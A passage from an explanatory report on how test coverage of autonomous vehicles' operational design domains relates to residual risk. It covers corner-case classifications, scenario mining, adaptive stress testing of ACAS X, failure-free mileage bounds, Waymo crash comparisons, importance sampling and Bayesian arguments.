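An embedding gap is also hard to act on. If the shuttle's developers find that 12% of the recorded images have no test nearby in the embedding space, they still need to work out what those images have in common. A regulator who asks about fog at junctions can't use the percentage, because it doesn't correspond to any condition in the ODD. The percentage also changes whenever the developers retrain the network, because retraining rearranges the embeddings.

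*SCOUT* (2025) tries to link a network's internal features to named driving situations. A large vision-language model first labels driving scenes with the kinds of situation they show. A much smaller model then learns to predict those labels from features that the vehicle's perception system has already computed. Developers can then label large amounts of driving with little computation and count the labels like any other attributes. But the small model copies the large one's mistakes, and it cannot label a condition that the perception system's features don't capture.

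*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) embeds whole traffic scenarios instead of single images. It proposes testing whether scenarios from the CARLA simulator cover those in Argoverse 2.0, a collection of recorded driving, by finding regions of the embedding space where recorded scenarios are dense and checking whether any simulated scenario lies there. This is a sensible way to find common situations that a simulator leaves out, but the density threshold excludes rare ones from the check.

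Stefani and colleagues regard coverage of the ODD's parameters and coverage of the embedding as complementary, and the evidence supports using both. The parameter cells give developers a finite list they can explain to a regulator. Embeddings can then show how varied the recordings within each cell are.

Suppose the shuttle has 40 recordings of a cyclist at a wet junction in daylight, and 35 of their embeddings lie close together. The developers look at the images and find that the 35 come from one afternoon with the same cyclist, so they need more recordings even though the table cell is full. The other five all have low sun shining into the camera, a condition missing from the shuttle's table. The developers can't tell from the embeddings whether the shuttle copes with low sun, but they can now test for it. If the shuttle often fails in low sun, they can add it to the table as a separate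 attribute.

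## How are rare and difficult cases found?

The shuttle's developers noticed low sun because five of their recordings happened to contain it and somebody looked at the images. Many failures are harder to find, and filling every cell in the table gives little protection against them because a single test is enough to fill a cell.

### A failure smaller than a cell

One cell covers a cyclist at a wet junction, in clear weather and daylight, with the shuttle moving at 10–20 km/h. The cyclist's distance, speed and direction can all vary within the cell. If the shuttle fails in 1% of the situations in the cell, ten independent random tests have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of missing the failure. Testers would need 299 tests in that cell for a 95% chance of finding it, and running that many in every cell would take 861,120 tests.

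A failure that fills only 1% of a cell can still span a wide range of each quantity it depends on. For example, if it depends on four continuous quantities and spans 31.6% of the range of each, it fills 0.316⁴, or about 1%, of the cell.

Narrower bins help a little. Dividing each of the four ranges into three gives 81 smaller cells. One random test in each finds the failure 81% of the time if the failure region lies inside a single cell. If the boundaries split the region evenly among 16 cells, the tests find the failure only 56% of the time, which is no better than 81 random tests in the undivided cell.

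Splitting a cell into smaller ones also doesn't help isolate a failure that depends on a quantity missing from the testers' table. If the shuttle fails only in low sun, and low sun is equally common throughout the cell, the failure still fills 1% of every smaller cell. If the tests run in a simulator whose sun is always high, no number of tests will find the failure.

### Classifications of corner cases

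A corner case is a rare or unusual input, or combination of conditions, that a system may handle badly. Researchers have classified corner cases partly to give developers a checklist. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues introduced a classification for cameras in 2020 and extended it in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021). Its five levels run from single pixels to whole sequences of images, in order of how hard the cases should be to detect.

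| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Local outlier | A leaf lands on the windscreen |
| Pixel | Global outlier | The image is overexposed as the car leaves a tunnel |
| Domain | Domain shift | A car from continental Europe arrives in Britain, where traffic keeps left |
| Object | Single-point anomaly | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly | A storm has blown a tree onto the road |
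| Scene | Collective anomaly | A demonstration fills the street |
| Scenario | Risky (familiar, dangerous) | The car overtakes a cyclist |
| Scenario | Novel (unfamiliar, harmless) | The car joins a motorway, which its training data never showed |
| Scenario | Anomalous (unfamiliar, dangerous) | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

Their examples of global outliers include a car that turns west at sunset and is blinded by the sun. The shuttle's developers would have found their missing condition by reading the list.

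In *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), Heidecker and colleagues extended the classification to radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They group the levels into three layers. The sensor layer covers faulty hardware, such as a broken lidar mirror, and physical effects, such as black cars that disappear from lidar data. The content layer covers domains, objects and scenes, and the temporal layer covers scenarios. They also add a method layer for failures of the machine-learning model, such as those caused by gaps in its training data.

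Developers can also turn a classification of corner cases into tests. In *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022) built a structured vocabulary of vehicles, actions, weather and corner-case levels. A designer still has to think of the corner case and write a short script for it, which the researchers' software converts into a scenario that runs in the CARLA simulator.

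Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that these lists ignore what a system has learned. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, yet BMW and Daimler sell automated systems that drive only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an input that, paired with its correct label, has a probability close to zero under the training data. By this definition, fog is a corner case for a model trained only in clear weather, until the developers add enough fog to the training data.

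This definition rightly depends on the system. Taken literally, though, it would make every new photograph a corner case, because no new photograph matches a training image pixel for pixel. Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate how densely the training data surround an image in a network's embedding space and set a threshold. This approach has the problem described in the previous section, where unusual embeddings barely predicted the errors of the planning network VAD. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also leaves out familiar dangers, such as overtaking a cyclist. Developers need both approaches, using the density of the training data to identify what the model has not seen and the lists to cover situations that are dangerous even when familiar.

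### Mining recordings for unusual items

A vehicle can record terabytes of data in an hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026), a paper on searching driving logs. People cannot look through it all, so they use scenario mining, the automatic search of recordings for events of interest.

The simplest method is to apply a rule, such as keeping every clip in which the time to collision falls below two seconds. This would include a clip in which the shuttle is 15 metres behind a car and closing at 10 metres per second. De Gelder and colleagues say that such measures of danger help to choose test scenarios but do not establish overall safety. The rule would also discard a clip in which the shuttle failed to notice a cyclist who was far enough away to keep the time to collision above two seconds.

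A second method scores rarity. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a pipeline where a language model extracts the elements of each scene from its written description. Software then gives each element an inverse document frequency, which is usually the logarithm of the total number of scenes divided by the number that contain the element. If 20,000 of 100,000 scenes contain a pedestrian and ten contain a horse, "pedestrian" scores ln 5 = 1.6 and "horse" scores ln 10,000 = 9.2. The researchers ranked the scenes, checked them by hand, and kept 1,000.

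Their method scores each element separately, so it can miss a rare combination of common elements. It also depends on the descriptions. If nobody wrote that the sun was low, low sun gets no score.

Newer methods use models that interpret images. The pipeline in *nuReasoning* (2026) has a vision-language model describe a clip, summarise how the vehicle moved, identify anything unusual and rate the clip's value from 1 to 10. An unusual element counts only if it clearly changed the vehicle's behaviour, such as by making it brake or wait. This rule excludes irrelevant oddities, such as a strange statue beside the road. But if the shuttle was driving itself and didn't react to a cyclist, the rule would also exclude the failure its developers most want to see. It is much safer to use on recordings of human drivers, who usually react.

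Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, built *WOD-E2E* (2025) by searching logs covering millions of miles with a combination of rules and language models. It sorted the scenarios into 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists and foreign objects such as animals or furniture. People picked the challenging scenarios in one category, "Spotlight", by hand, which suggests that the automatic search was not enough by itself.

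*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tests how well software finds events in recorded drives, using 10,000 plain-language descriptions of events in 1,000 drives. Vision-language models used without adaptation performed poorly. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026), an entry in a competition on the same recordings, reports, among other difficulties, that tracking software sometimes loses a vehicle or confuses it with another, and that words such as "passing" and "overtaking" can imply different conditions. Each recording lasts 15 seconds, so the full set covers only about four hours of driving.

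Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user in the road, and a detector finds 99% of such clips and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million clips, it flags 99 real cases and 9,999 false ones, so about 99% of the flagged clips are false alarms. Reviewers still have to check only about 10,000 clips instead of a million.

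Unlike the methods that follow, mining lets developers estimate how often an event happens, if they know how many clips they searched and what share of real cases the detector finds. They learn that share by checking a random sample of rejected clips. The sample has to be large because only about one rejected clip in a million shows a missed case. However, mining finds only events that happened in front of a recording vehicle.

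### Testing at the limits of the domain

Developers who want to go beyond their recordings can start with boundary testing, which means running tests just inside and just outside each limit of the ODD. If the shuttle's domain allows rain of up to 10 mm per hour, they would test just below and just above that rate. Testing both ends of the range this way for six continuous attributes takes 24 tests.

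The correct behaviour changes at the limit. Inside it, the shuttle should drive safely. Outside it, the shuttle should notice that it has left its domain and stop or hand over control. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which concerns vehicles that a remote operator can take over, distinguishes three outcomes:

- The system sees the limit coming and a remote operator takes over as planned.
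- The system doesn't notice the limit and keeps driving outside its domain.
- The system detects that it has reached the limit and begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over.

A test that checks only for collisions would pass a shuttle that drove on through a downpour outside its domain and avoided a collision by luck. The test therefore also has to record whether the shuttle detected that it was leaving the domain. It has to begin inside the domain, because the vehicle needs to plan its manoeuvre while it can still carry it out safely. Rain that builds up over ten minutes and roadworks that appear around a bend are different tests because they leave the vehicle different amounts of time to plan.

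Sensor errors can make the shuttle misjudge whether rainfall is above its limit of 10 mm per hour. Suppose its rain sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 mm per hour. At a true rainfall of 11 mm per hour, the sensor reads below 10 about 31% of the time, and the shuttle wrongly keeps going. If the developers make the shuttle stop at a reading of 7 instead, it wrongly keeps going only about 2% of the time. But it then also stops about 69% of the time at a true rainfall of 8 mm per hour, which is inside its domain. One test on each side of the limit would not reveal this trade-off.

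Testing each limit separately also misses failures that occur only when several attributes are extreme at once. Six continuous attributes give 2⁶ = 64 corners, where every attribute is at one end of its range, and random tests seldom come near them. If tests are spread uniformly over the domain, 47% have at least one attribute in the top or bottom 5% of its range, but only one in a million has all six there.

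Published results on boundary testing are scarce. In one example, the locomotive that Schäfer and Cichon tested missed the largest cubes. *ODD boundary coverage* (Learnout, 2026), a talk scheduled for November 2026, proposes a metric of the same name. According to the abstract, the metric measures whether tests exercise the limits of a domain, and a tool from Deontic, the company Learnout heads, infers the domain from existing tests when necessary. The abstract gives no formula or results. Inferring the domain from the tests is risky because the apparent limits may only be where the testers stopped.

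### Searching a simulator for failures

Falsification uses a search algorithm to find a failure, instead of trying to prove that none exists. Adaptive stress testing is a version that looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. The goal was to find near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

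The method works as follows:

1. The testers build a simulator that contains the real collision-avoidance software, the aircraft and the pilots. A statistical model based on radar data gives the probability of each manoeuvre that a pilot might make.
2. They draw a starting position for the aircraft and keep it fixed.
3. At each time step, the search algorithm picks a seed, a number that determines the simulator's random draws. The simulator uses it to choose the pilots' next manoeuvres and moves the aircraft.
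4. The simulator returns the probability density of those manoeuvres, whether a near-collision has occurred, and how close the aircraft came.
5. The algorithm turns these values into a reward. It then runs the encounter again, favouring seeds that led to high rewards and sometimes trying new ones.
6. After 2,000 simulated encounters, it returns the one with the highest total reward.

The reward is

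- log p(x | s) at each step before the end, where p(x | s) is the probability density of manoeuvre x in situation s
- a fixed bonus at the end if there was a near-collision
- minus the smallest distance between the aircraft at the end if there was none

The last term guides the search towards closer encounters before it has found any failure. If the bonus is large enough, the search first looks for a failure and then for a more likely one. Adding the logarithms of the step densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so a higher total means a more likely encounter. Suppose two three-step encounters both end in a near-collision. One has densities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a log total of −2.1, and the other has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, with a total of −4.8. The first scores higher because the second needs one very improbable manoeuvre.

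The algorithm found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so the one told to climb did so from below the other.

The three-aircraft search also exposed a design problem that the development team already knew about and was working on. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. Lee and colleagues considered many of the other failures very unlikely in practice, such as those in which a pilot first manoeuvred sharply against the advice.

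The researchers also ran the older system, TCAS, alongside ACAS X and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X was safer overall, but the search revealed situations in which it was worse. For example, it tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

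The failures a search finds depend on its algorithm. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by the tree search Lee and colleagues had used, so the "most likely failure" is only the most likely one found so far. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, studied a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. Without a distance measure to guide it, a search that earns rewards for likely actions may learn to take only those actions and never reach a failure. Their algorithm found failures in scenarios where other learning methods had found none.

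Newer work applies these searches more widely and tries to find more useful failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses adaptive stress testing for maritime systems. *Dynasto* (2026) combines learned behaviour for an opposing vehicle with an evolutionary search over starting conditions to find failures that are varied and plausible.

Implausible scenarios are a problem in industry. Practitioners involved in the review *From Research to Practice* (2026) found the scenarios from one search method hard to interpret. They warned that looking only for broken requirements, such as speeding, may produce unrealistic scenarios. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that crude simulator models of sensors and weather can produce failures that would not happen on the road and hide ones that would.

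### What a search leaves unknown

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches, the algorithm found no near-collision. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether none was reachable from those starting positions or the search missed one. A search that simulated 3,000 encounters without a near-collision would not give the same assurance as 3,000 independent random encounters, because the search chooses each encounter based on earlier ones and may have run most of them in one small part of the space.

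A search that finds no failures does not establish coverage. Developers can count the cells that its runs visited, but this count measures where the search went and has all the weaknesses of cell coverage. Finding many failures does not establish coverage either, because a search that rewards likely failures can return the same one repeatedly.

The search also doesn't give usable probabilities for the failures it finds. The 18% is the share of starting positions from which a search for failures found one, and the researchers drew those positions from encounters that were likely to become dangerous. In almost six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a thousand times lower.

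Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each failure, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the crossing described above, and call it an unnormalised measure of likelihood. The density can help rank failures, but it is not the chance that a failure will happen. Its value depends on the units. If the model draws one vertical rate per second for 36 seconds, expressing the rate in feet per minute instead of feet per second divides the density by 60³⁶, or about 10⁶⁴.

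The most likely single failure may also contribute little to the total risk. If one failure has a probability of one in a million, and another has 1,000 variations with a probability of one in ten million each, the second is 100 times more likely overall. A search for the most likely single failure would still return the first.

Testers can estimate the probability of failures by importance sampling, which corrects for how much more often events occur in the search than in real use. For one known failure, a simpler method is to run ordinary random tests in the cell where it occurred. If the shuttle fails in 10 of 1,000 such tests, and one in 10,000 of its encounters falls in that cell, this failure should occur about once in a million encounters. The estimate is valid only if the tests vary the conditions within the cell as real use does, and it does not cover failures that the search missed.

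## How much can coverage say about the risk that remains?

Failures that no test has exposed add to the shuttle's residual risk, the probability of harm that remains after testing and correction. Developers can't list those failures but can put an upper limit on how often they happen. The simplest limit comes from a set of tests that all passed.

### What an unbroken run of passes establishes

Suppose the shuttle fails in a share p of its encounters, and the developers test n independent encounters drawn at random from real use. It passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

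(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 3,000 passes, the limit is about one failure in 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would finish without a failure. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this shuttle's rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the developers knew before testing.

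A failure makes the limit looser. With one failure in n tests, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

As with the Good-Turing estimate, encounters from the same trip may not be independent. If the 3,000 encounters come from 300 trips, the limit could be closer to 1%.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

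That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. By the same method, showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before launch, although a few million miles could be enough to assess injury and crash rates, since injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths.

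Aerospace engineers had encountered the same limit decades earlier. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complains that Kalra and Paddock cite neither of the two earlier papers on it, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. But its record includes at least one death, and one death raises the distance needed to pass their test to about 435 million miles. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was struck by another car.

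The national fatality rate is also a poor benchmark. When someone dies in a collision between a Waymo and an ordinary car, national statistics divide the death by the miles of both vehicles, but Waymo's own record divides it by only the Waymo's miles. Waymo describes the same problem for crashes in general. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo therefore compares its rate of crashed vehicles with that of human drivers in the same cities, weighting areas by where its cars drive.

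| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper limit for a count of three is about 7.8, so chance can't explain the gap. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

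The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The researchers judged from written descriptions which incidents a person would have reported, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

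This is strong evidence about the conditions in which the cars have driven, but Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, and the comparison leaves out freeways. The evidence also comes from a fleet already in service. A contributor whom Les quotes in the same mailing-list discussion points out that Kalra and Paddock asked the harder question of how to tell, before approval, whether a new type of vehicle will be safe.

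### Adding up the risk over cells

Developers who test before launch rarely have a random sample of real use. They have many tests in some cells and none in others, so they have to weight the results, as the dog and cat testers could have done:

Total failure rate = sum over all cells of (exposure × failure rate)

Exposure is the share of encounters that fall in the cell, and it is taken from the operational profile. Suppose the shuttle's developers sort all its encounters into three groups, and every test has passed.

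| Conditions | Exposure | Tests | Upper limit on failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Less common | 9.9% | 300 | 0.01 | 0.00099 |
| Untested | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| **Total** | 100% | 3,300 | | **0.0029** |

The shuttle could therefore be failing in up to 29 of every 10,000 encounters. A third of those possible failures come from untested conditions that make up a thousandth of its service, because the developers have to allow for the shuttle failing every time it meets them.

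The table also shows that new tests would lower the total most in the untested conditions. Thirty passes there would lower it to about 0.0020, while another 27,000 passes in common conditions would lower it to about 0.0021.

Each of the two tested groups has a limit that may be wrong 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be almost 10%. The usual correction sets each limit at 97.5% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 3.7 and raises the total to 0.0033. This is too cautious when every test has passed. If both groups failed at their limits, the chance of 3,300 passes would be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, so the results rule out that combination. In the worst remaining case, all the failures are in one group, which contributes at most 0.00099. Adding 0.001 for the untested conditions gives a total limit of about 0.0020 at 95% confidence, half of which comes from those conditions.

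The difference between the two calculations is very large when there are many cells. Suppose developers run one random test in each of the shuttle's 2,880 cells, and all of them pass. A single pass limits a cell's failure rate only to 95%, so adding up the separate limits gives a useless total of 95%. Treated jointly, with all cells equally common, the 2,880 passes limit the total to 3 ÷ 2,880, or about 0.1%. But if one cell accounts for 10% of encounters and still has only one test, the joint limit rises to 9.5%. Cell coverage is 100% in both cases, but the limits differ because they depend on the share of encounters each test represents.

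All of this assumes that the tests in a cell are a random sample of what happens there. That assumption would be unnecessary under the strict form of the uniformity hypothesis, in which the system behaves alike throughout a cell, because one pass would then show that the system passes everywhere in the cell. The total failure rate could be no higher than the exposure of the untested cells, or 0.1% in the example, so coverage weighted by exposure would directly give a limit on risk. The strict form is hard to believe for a neural network. Under Wiesbrock's weaker form, in which only the failure rate is uniform, the limits in the table still apply.

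The exposure figures are also uncertain. If the 0.1% came from ten of 10,000 recorded encounters, its 95% upper limit is about 0.17%, and using that limit raises the table's total to 0.0036. Exposure errors matter most for the untested group because its exposure is added to the total in full, while a tested group's exposure is first multiplied by a failure rate of 0.01 or less.

Finally, the formula gives a failure rate, but many failures harm nobody. To get residual risk, developers multiply each cell's failure rate by the chance that a failure there causes harm. Missing a cyclist at a junction should count for more than missing one 50 metres away.

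### Testing the dangerous conditions more often

Weighting also lets testers run rare, dangerous conditions far more often than they occur in use, provided they know how often that is. This is importance sampling:

Estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ number of tests) × sum over failed tests of (probability in use ÷ probability in testing)

Suppose one in 10,000 of the shuttle's encounters involves black ice, the shuttle fails in 10% of those, and it never fails otherwise. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. Estimating that rate to within 20% by ordinary random testing takes about 9.6 million tests, nearly all of them uneventful. If half of the tests involve black ice, each failure on ice gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and about 1,800 tests give the same precision.

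Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this idea to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They modelled ordinary drivers from recorded driving, then trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. Most moments on the road are uneventful and teach the software nothing, so they removed those and trained on the safety-critical ones, which is why the method is called "dense".

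"Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles" describes tests of a real car running the Autoware driving software on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated surrounding traffic. It reports that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the result. That speed-up would cut Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles to between 88,000 and 8.8 million, though the same factor may not apply to deaths or to every vehicle.

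The estimate is unbiased only relative to the traffic model. If drivers in the model cut in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities, but real drivers do so once in 2,000, the estimated contribution of failures in these cut-ins to the risk is five times too low.

Importance sampling can measure the risk from known dangers with relatively few tests, but it does little to bound the risk from unknown ones. In the black-ice example, about 900 of the 1,800 tests take place in ordinary conditions. If all of those pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions is 3 ÷ 900, or 0.33%, which is about 330 times the estimated total. A single failure among them would multiply the estimate by more than 100. The testers can trust the estimate of one in 100,000 only if they have some other reason to believe that ordinary conditions are safe.

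### Using evidence from before the tests

Developers usually have other reasons for confidence, such as design analyses, simulations and experience with earlier versions. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine these with test results. It starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as results arrive. But few developers can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the estimated failure rate can depend heavily on them.

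Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The developers state only that, before the test driving, they have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. They then want to claim that it is below a higher value b. Of all the starting probabilities that agree with their statement, the method uses the least favourable. This places θ exactly at ε, and the rest just above b, where the vehicle would break the claim but be as hard as possible to catch. After n trials without a failure,

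Confidence in the claim ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Take b as the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε as a tenth of it.

| Confidence beforehand that the car is ten times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 75% | 188 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

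Good prior evidence can therefore replace much of the driving, but sceptics need more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The prior evidence must also support a lower rate than the one claimed. If ε equals b, the formula returns θ however many miles the cars drive, because the worst-case assumption puts the remaining probability on a rate almost indistinguishable from b.

Coverage can enter the calculation through θ. A developer who has tested every pair of conditions has some reason to be more confident than one who has tested only in sunshine. But the formula provides no way to convert a pairwise coverage of 95% into a value of θ, and the gain may be small, since doubling coverage revealed no more faults in the York experiments. If developers used test driving to help arrive at θ, they can't also count those miles as trials, because that would use the same evidence twice.

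### Many hazards, each very rare

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, has made the best-known objection to all such reasoning. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argues that the usual cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety if the real world has a "heavy tail" of surprises. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes this tail as a huge number of rare events, each probably missing from the training data, that together pose a risk too large to ignore.

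Two hypothetical vehicles show why the shape of the tail matters. Both have a fatal failure once in ten million miles, about nine times the US rate of road deaths. Their developers test them for 100 million miles on a track or in simulation, where nobody gets hurt.

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each hazard | 1 in 100 million miles | 1 in 1 trillion miles |
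| Failures expected in 100 million miles | 10 | 10 |
| Risk removed by fixing every hazard seen | 63% | 0.01% |

The test records of vehicles A and B look equally bad, but fixing the problems found in testing makes A much safer and B hardly any safer. B's developers would need to drive about 690 billion miles to find the hazards that make up half of its risk.

The failure-free bound holds despite this objection because a random sample of driving includes rare hazards in proportion to their frequency. A record of 275 million miles without a death therefore puts an upper limit on the total death rate, whether ten hazards or 100,000 contribute to it. Driving that many miles is expensive, so developers use cells and targeted tests, which both depend on somebody having listed the hazards.

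Developers can also tell from the failures which vehicle they have. A's failures would include repeats, while nearly all of B's would be of different types, giving B a high Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share. Repairs may also remove more risk than the table shows. If each fix removes 1,000 similar hazards, ten fixes remove about 10% of B's risk. Koopman himself thinks that generalising from observed road data to classes of unusual situations will help.

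Waymo answers that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter situations such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, and its crash rates would not be so low if the cars couldn't handle them. This is a good answer for hazards that recur every week or every year, but a weaker one for the hazards Koopman has in mind, which by definition have mostly not happened yet.

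The remaining option is to make unfamiliar conditions less dangerous. If the shuttle recognised 90% of untested conditions and stopped safely, the last row of the earlier table would contribute 0.0001 instead of 0.001. The developers would have to support the 90% figure with tests in conditions they had kept out of the training data, and they could never be sure that these resembled the conditions nobody had thought of.

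### Simulators and software updates

Most of the shuttle's 3,300 tests would probably take place in a simulator. Passing them limits its failure rate in the simulator, and the developers need one more term to reach the road:

Real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of encounters that the vehicle passes in simulation but fails in reality

Developers can measure the added term by running the same encounters in simulation and in real tests. If 3,000 matched pairs contain no such disagreement, the limit on the term is 0.001. But the 3,000 real tests in those pairs would have given the same limit without a simulator. So for common conditions, simulation doesn't reduce the number of real tests this calculation needs unless the developers have another reason to trust the simulator.

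Simulator error adds less to the total in rare conditions, because it is weighted by their share of service. If 300 matched pairs on a track reveal no disagreement in conditions that make up 0.1% of service, the disagreement rate there is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The simulator's error then adds at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the total. Running 300 tests on a skid pan is feasible, but collecting 300 such cases on the road would take about 300,000 encounters.

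Waymo has similarly used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result supports the low rate of serious crashes on the road, but how strongly depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces what the sensors would have detected.

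Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the environment where the cars drive potentially invalidates previous experience, even from real miles. Suppose a company updates its software weekly, its cars drive 5 million miles a week, and it counts only miles driven with the current version. Human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash in that distance, at Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. A new version exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 35% chance of getting through the week without one.

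Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions. It defends this by noting that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool data from several manufacturers, and that most of its miles are recent because the fleet has grown. The pooled figure measures the effect of the service so far. Waymo separately assesses whether a new release is safe by evaluating each candidate against its own acceptance criteria before launch.

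There are also two statistical replies. Conservative Bayesian inference can treat the old version's record as prior evidence for the new one, at a confidence that the developers reduce to allow for the change. Or they can limit how much changed:

New failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of encounters in which the new version behaves differently

If the old and new versions differ in one of every 100,000 encounters, the update can add at most one failure per 100,000 encounters. This bound works well for a small repair to conventional code. But retraining a neural network can change its output slightly for almost every input, and the developers then have to decide which differences are too small to matter.

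### Which assumptions can developers check?

A coverage figure becomes a risk figure only with the help of several assumptions, some of which developers can test.

| Assumption | How to check it | What the check can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The exposure of each cell is right | Record conditions in service and compare | Conditions too rare to have appeared yet |
| The list of cells leaves out nothing important | Estimate the share of unseen types from the recordings | What the unseen types are, and how dangerous |
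| Tests in a cell represent use in that cell | Draw them at random, then split the cell and compare failure rates | Failures too rare to appear in either part |
| Tests are independent | Group them by trip, day and place and look for clusters of failures | Causes shared by every test, such as one faulty camera model |
| A pass means safe behaviour | Have people review a random sample of passes | Dangers that the reviewers don't recognise |
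| Results carry over from simulator to road | Run matched tests in both | Conditions that nobody can stage safely |
| The system and its surroundings stay the same | Compare versions on the same encounters and monitor traffic | Changes that have not happened yet |

Continuing to check exposure after launch can give an early warning. Suppose the shuttle's developers allowed for 0.1% of encounters to be in untested conditions, but 40 of the first 10,000 are. The exposure is then about 0.4%, and the limit on the total failure rate doubles from 0.0029 to about 0.0059, even if the shuttle hasn't failed once. The developers can then restrict the ODD or run the missing tests before an accident happens.

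## What do regulators require developers to show about coverage?

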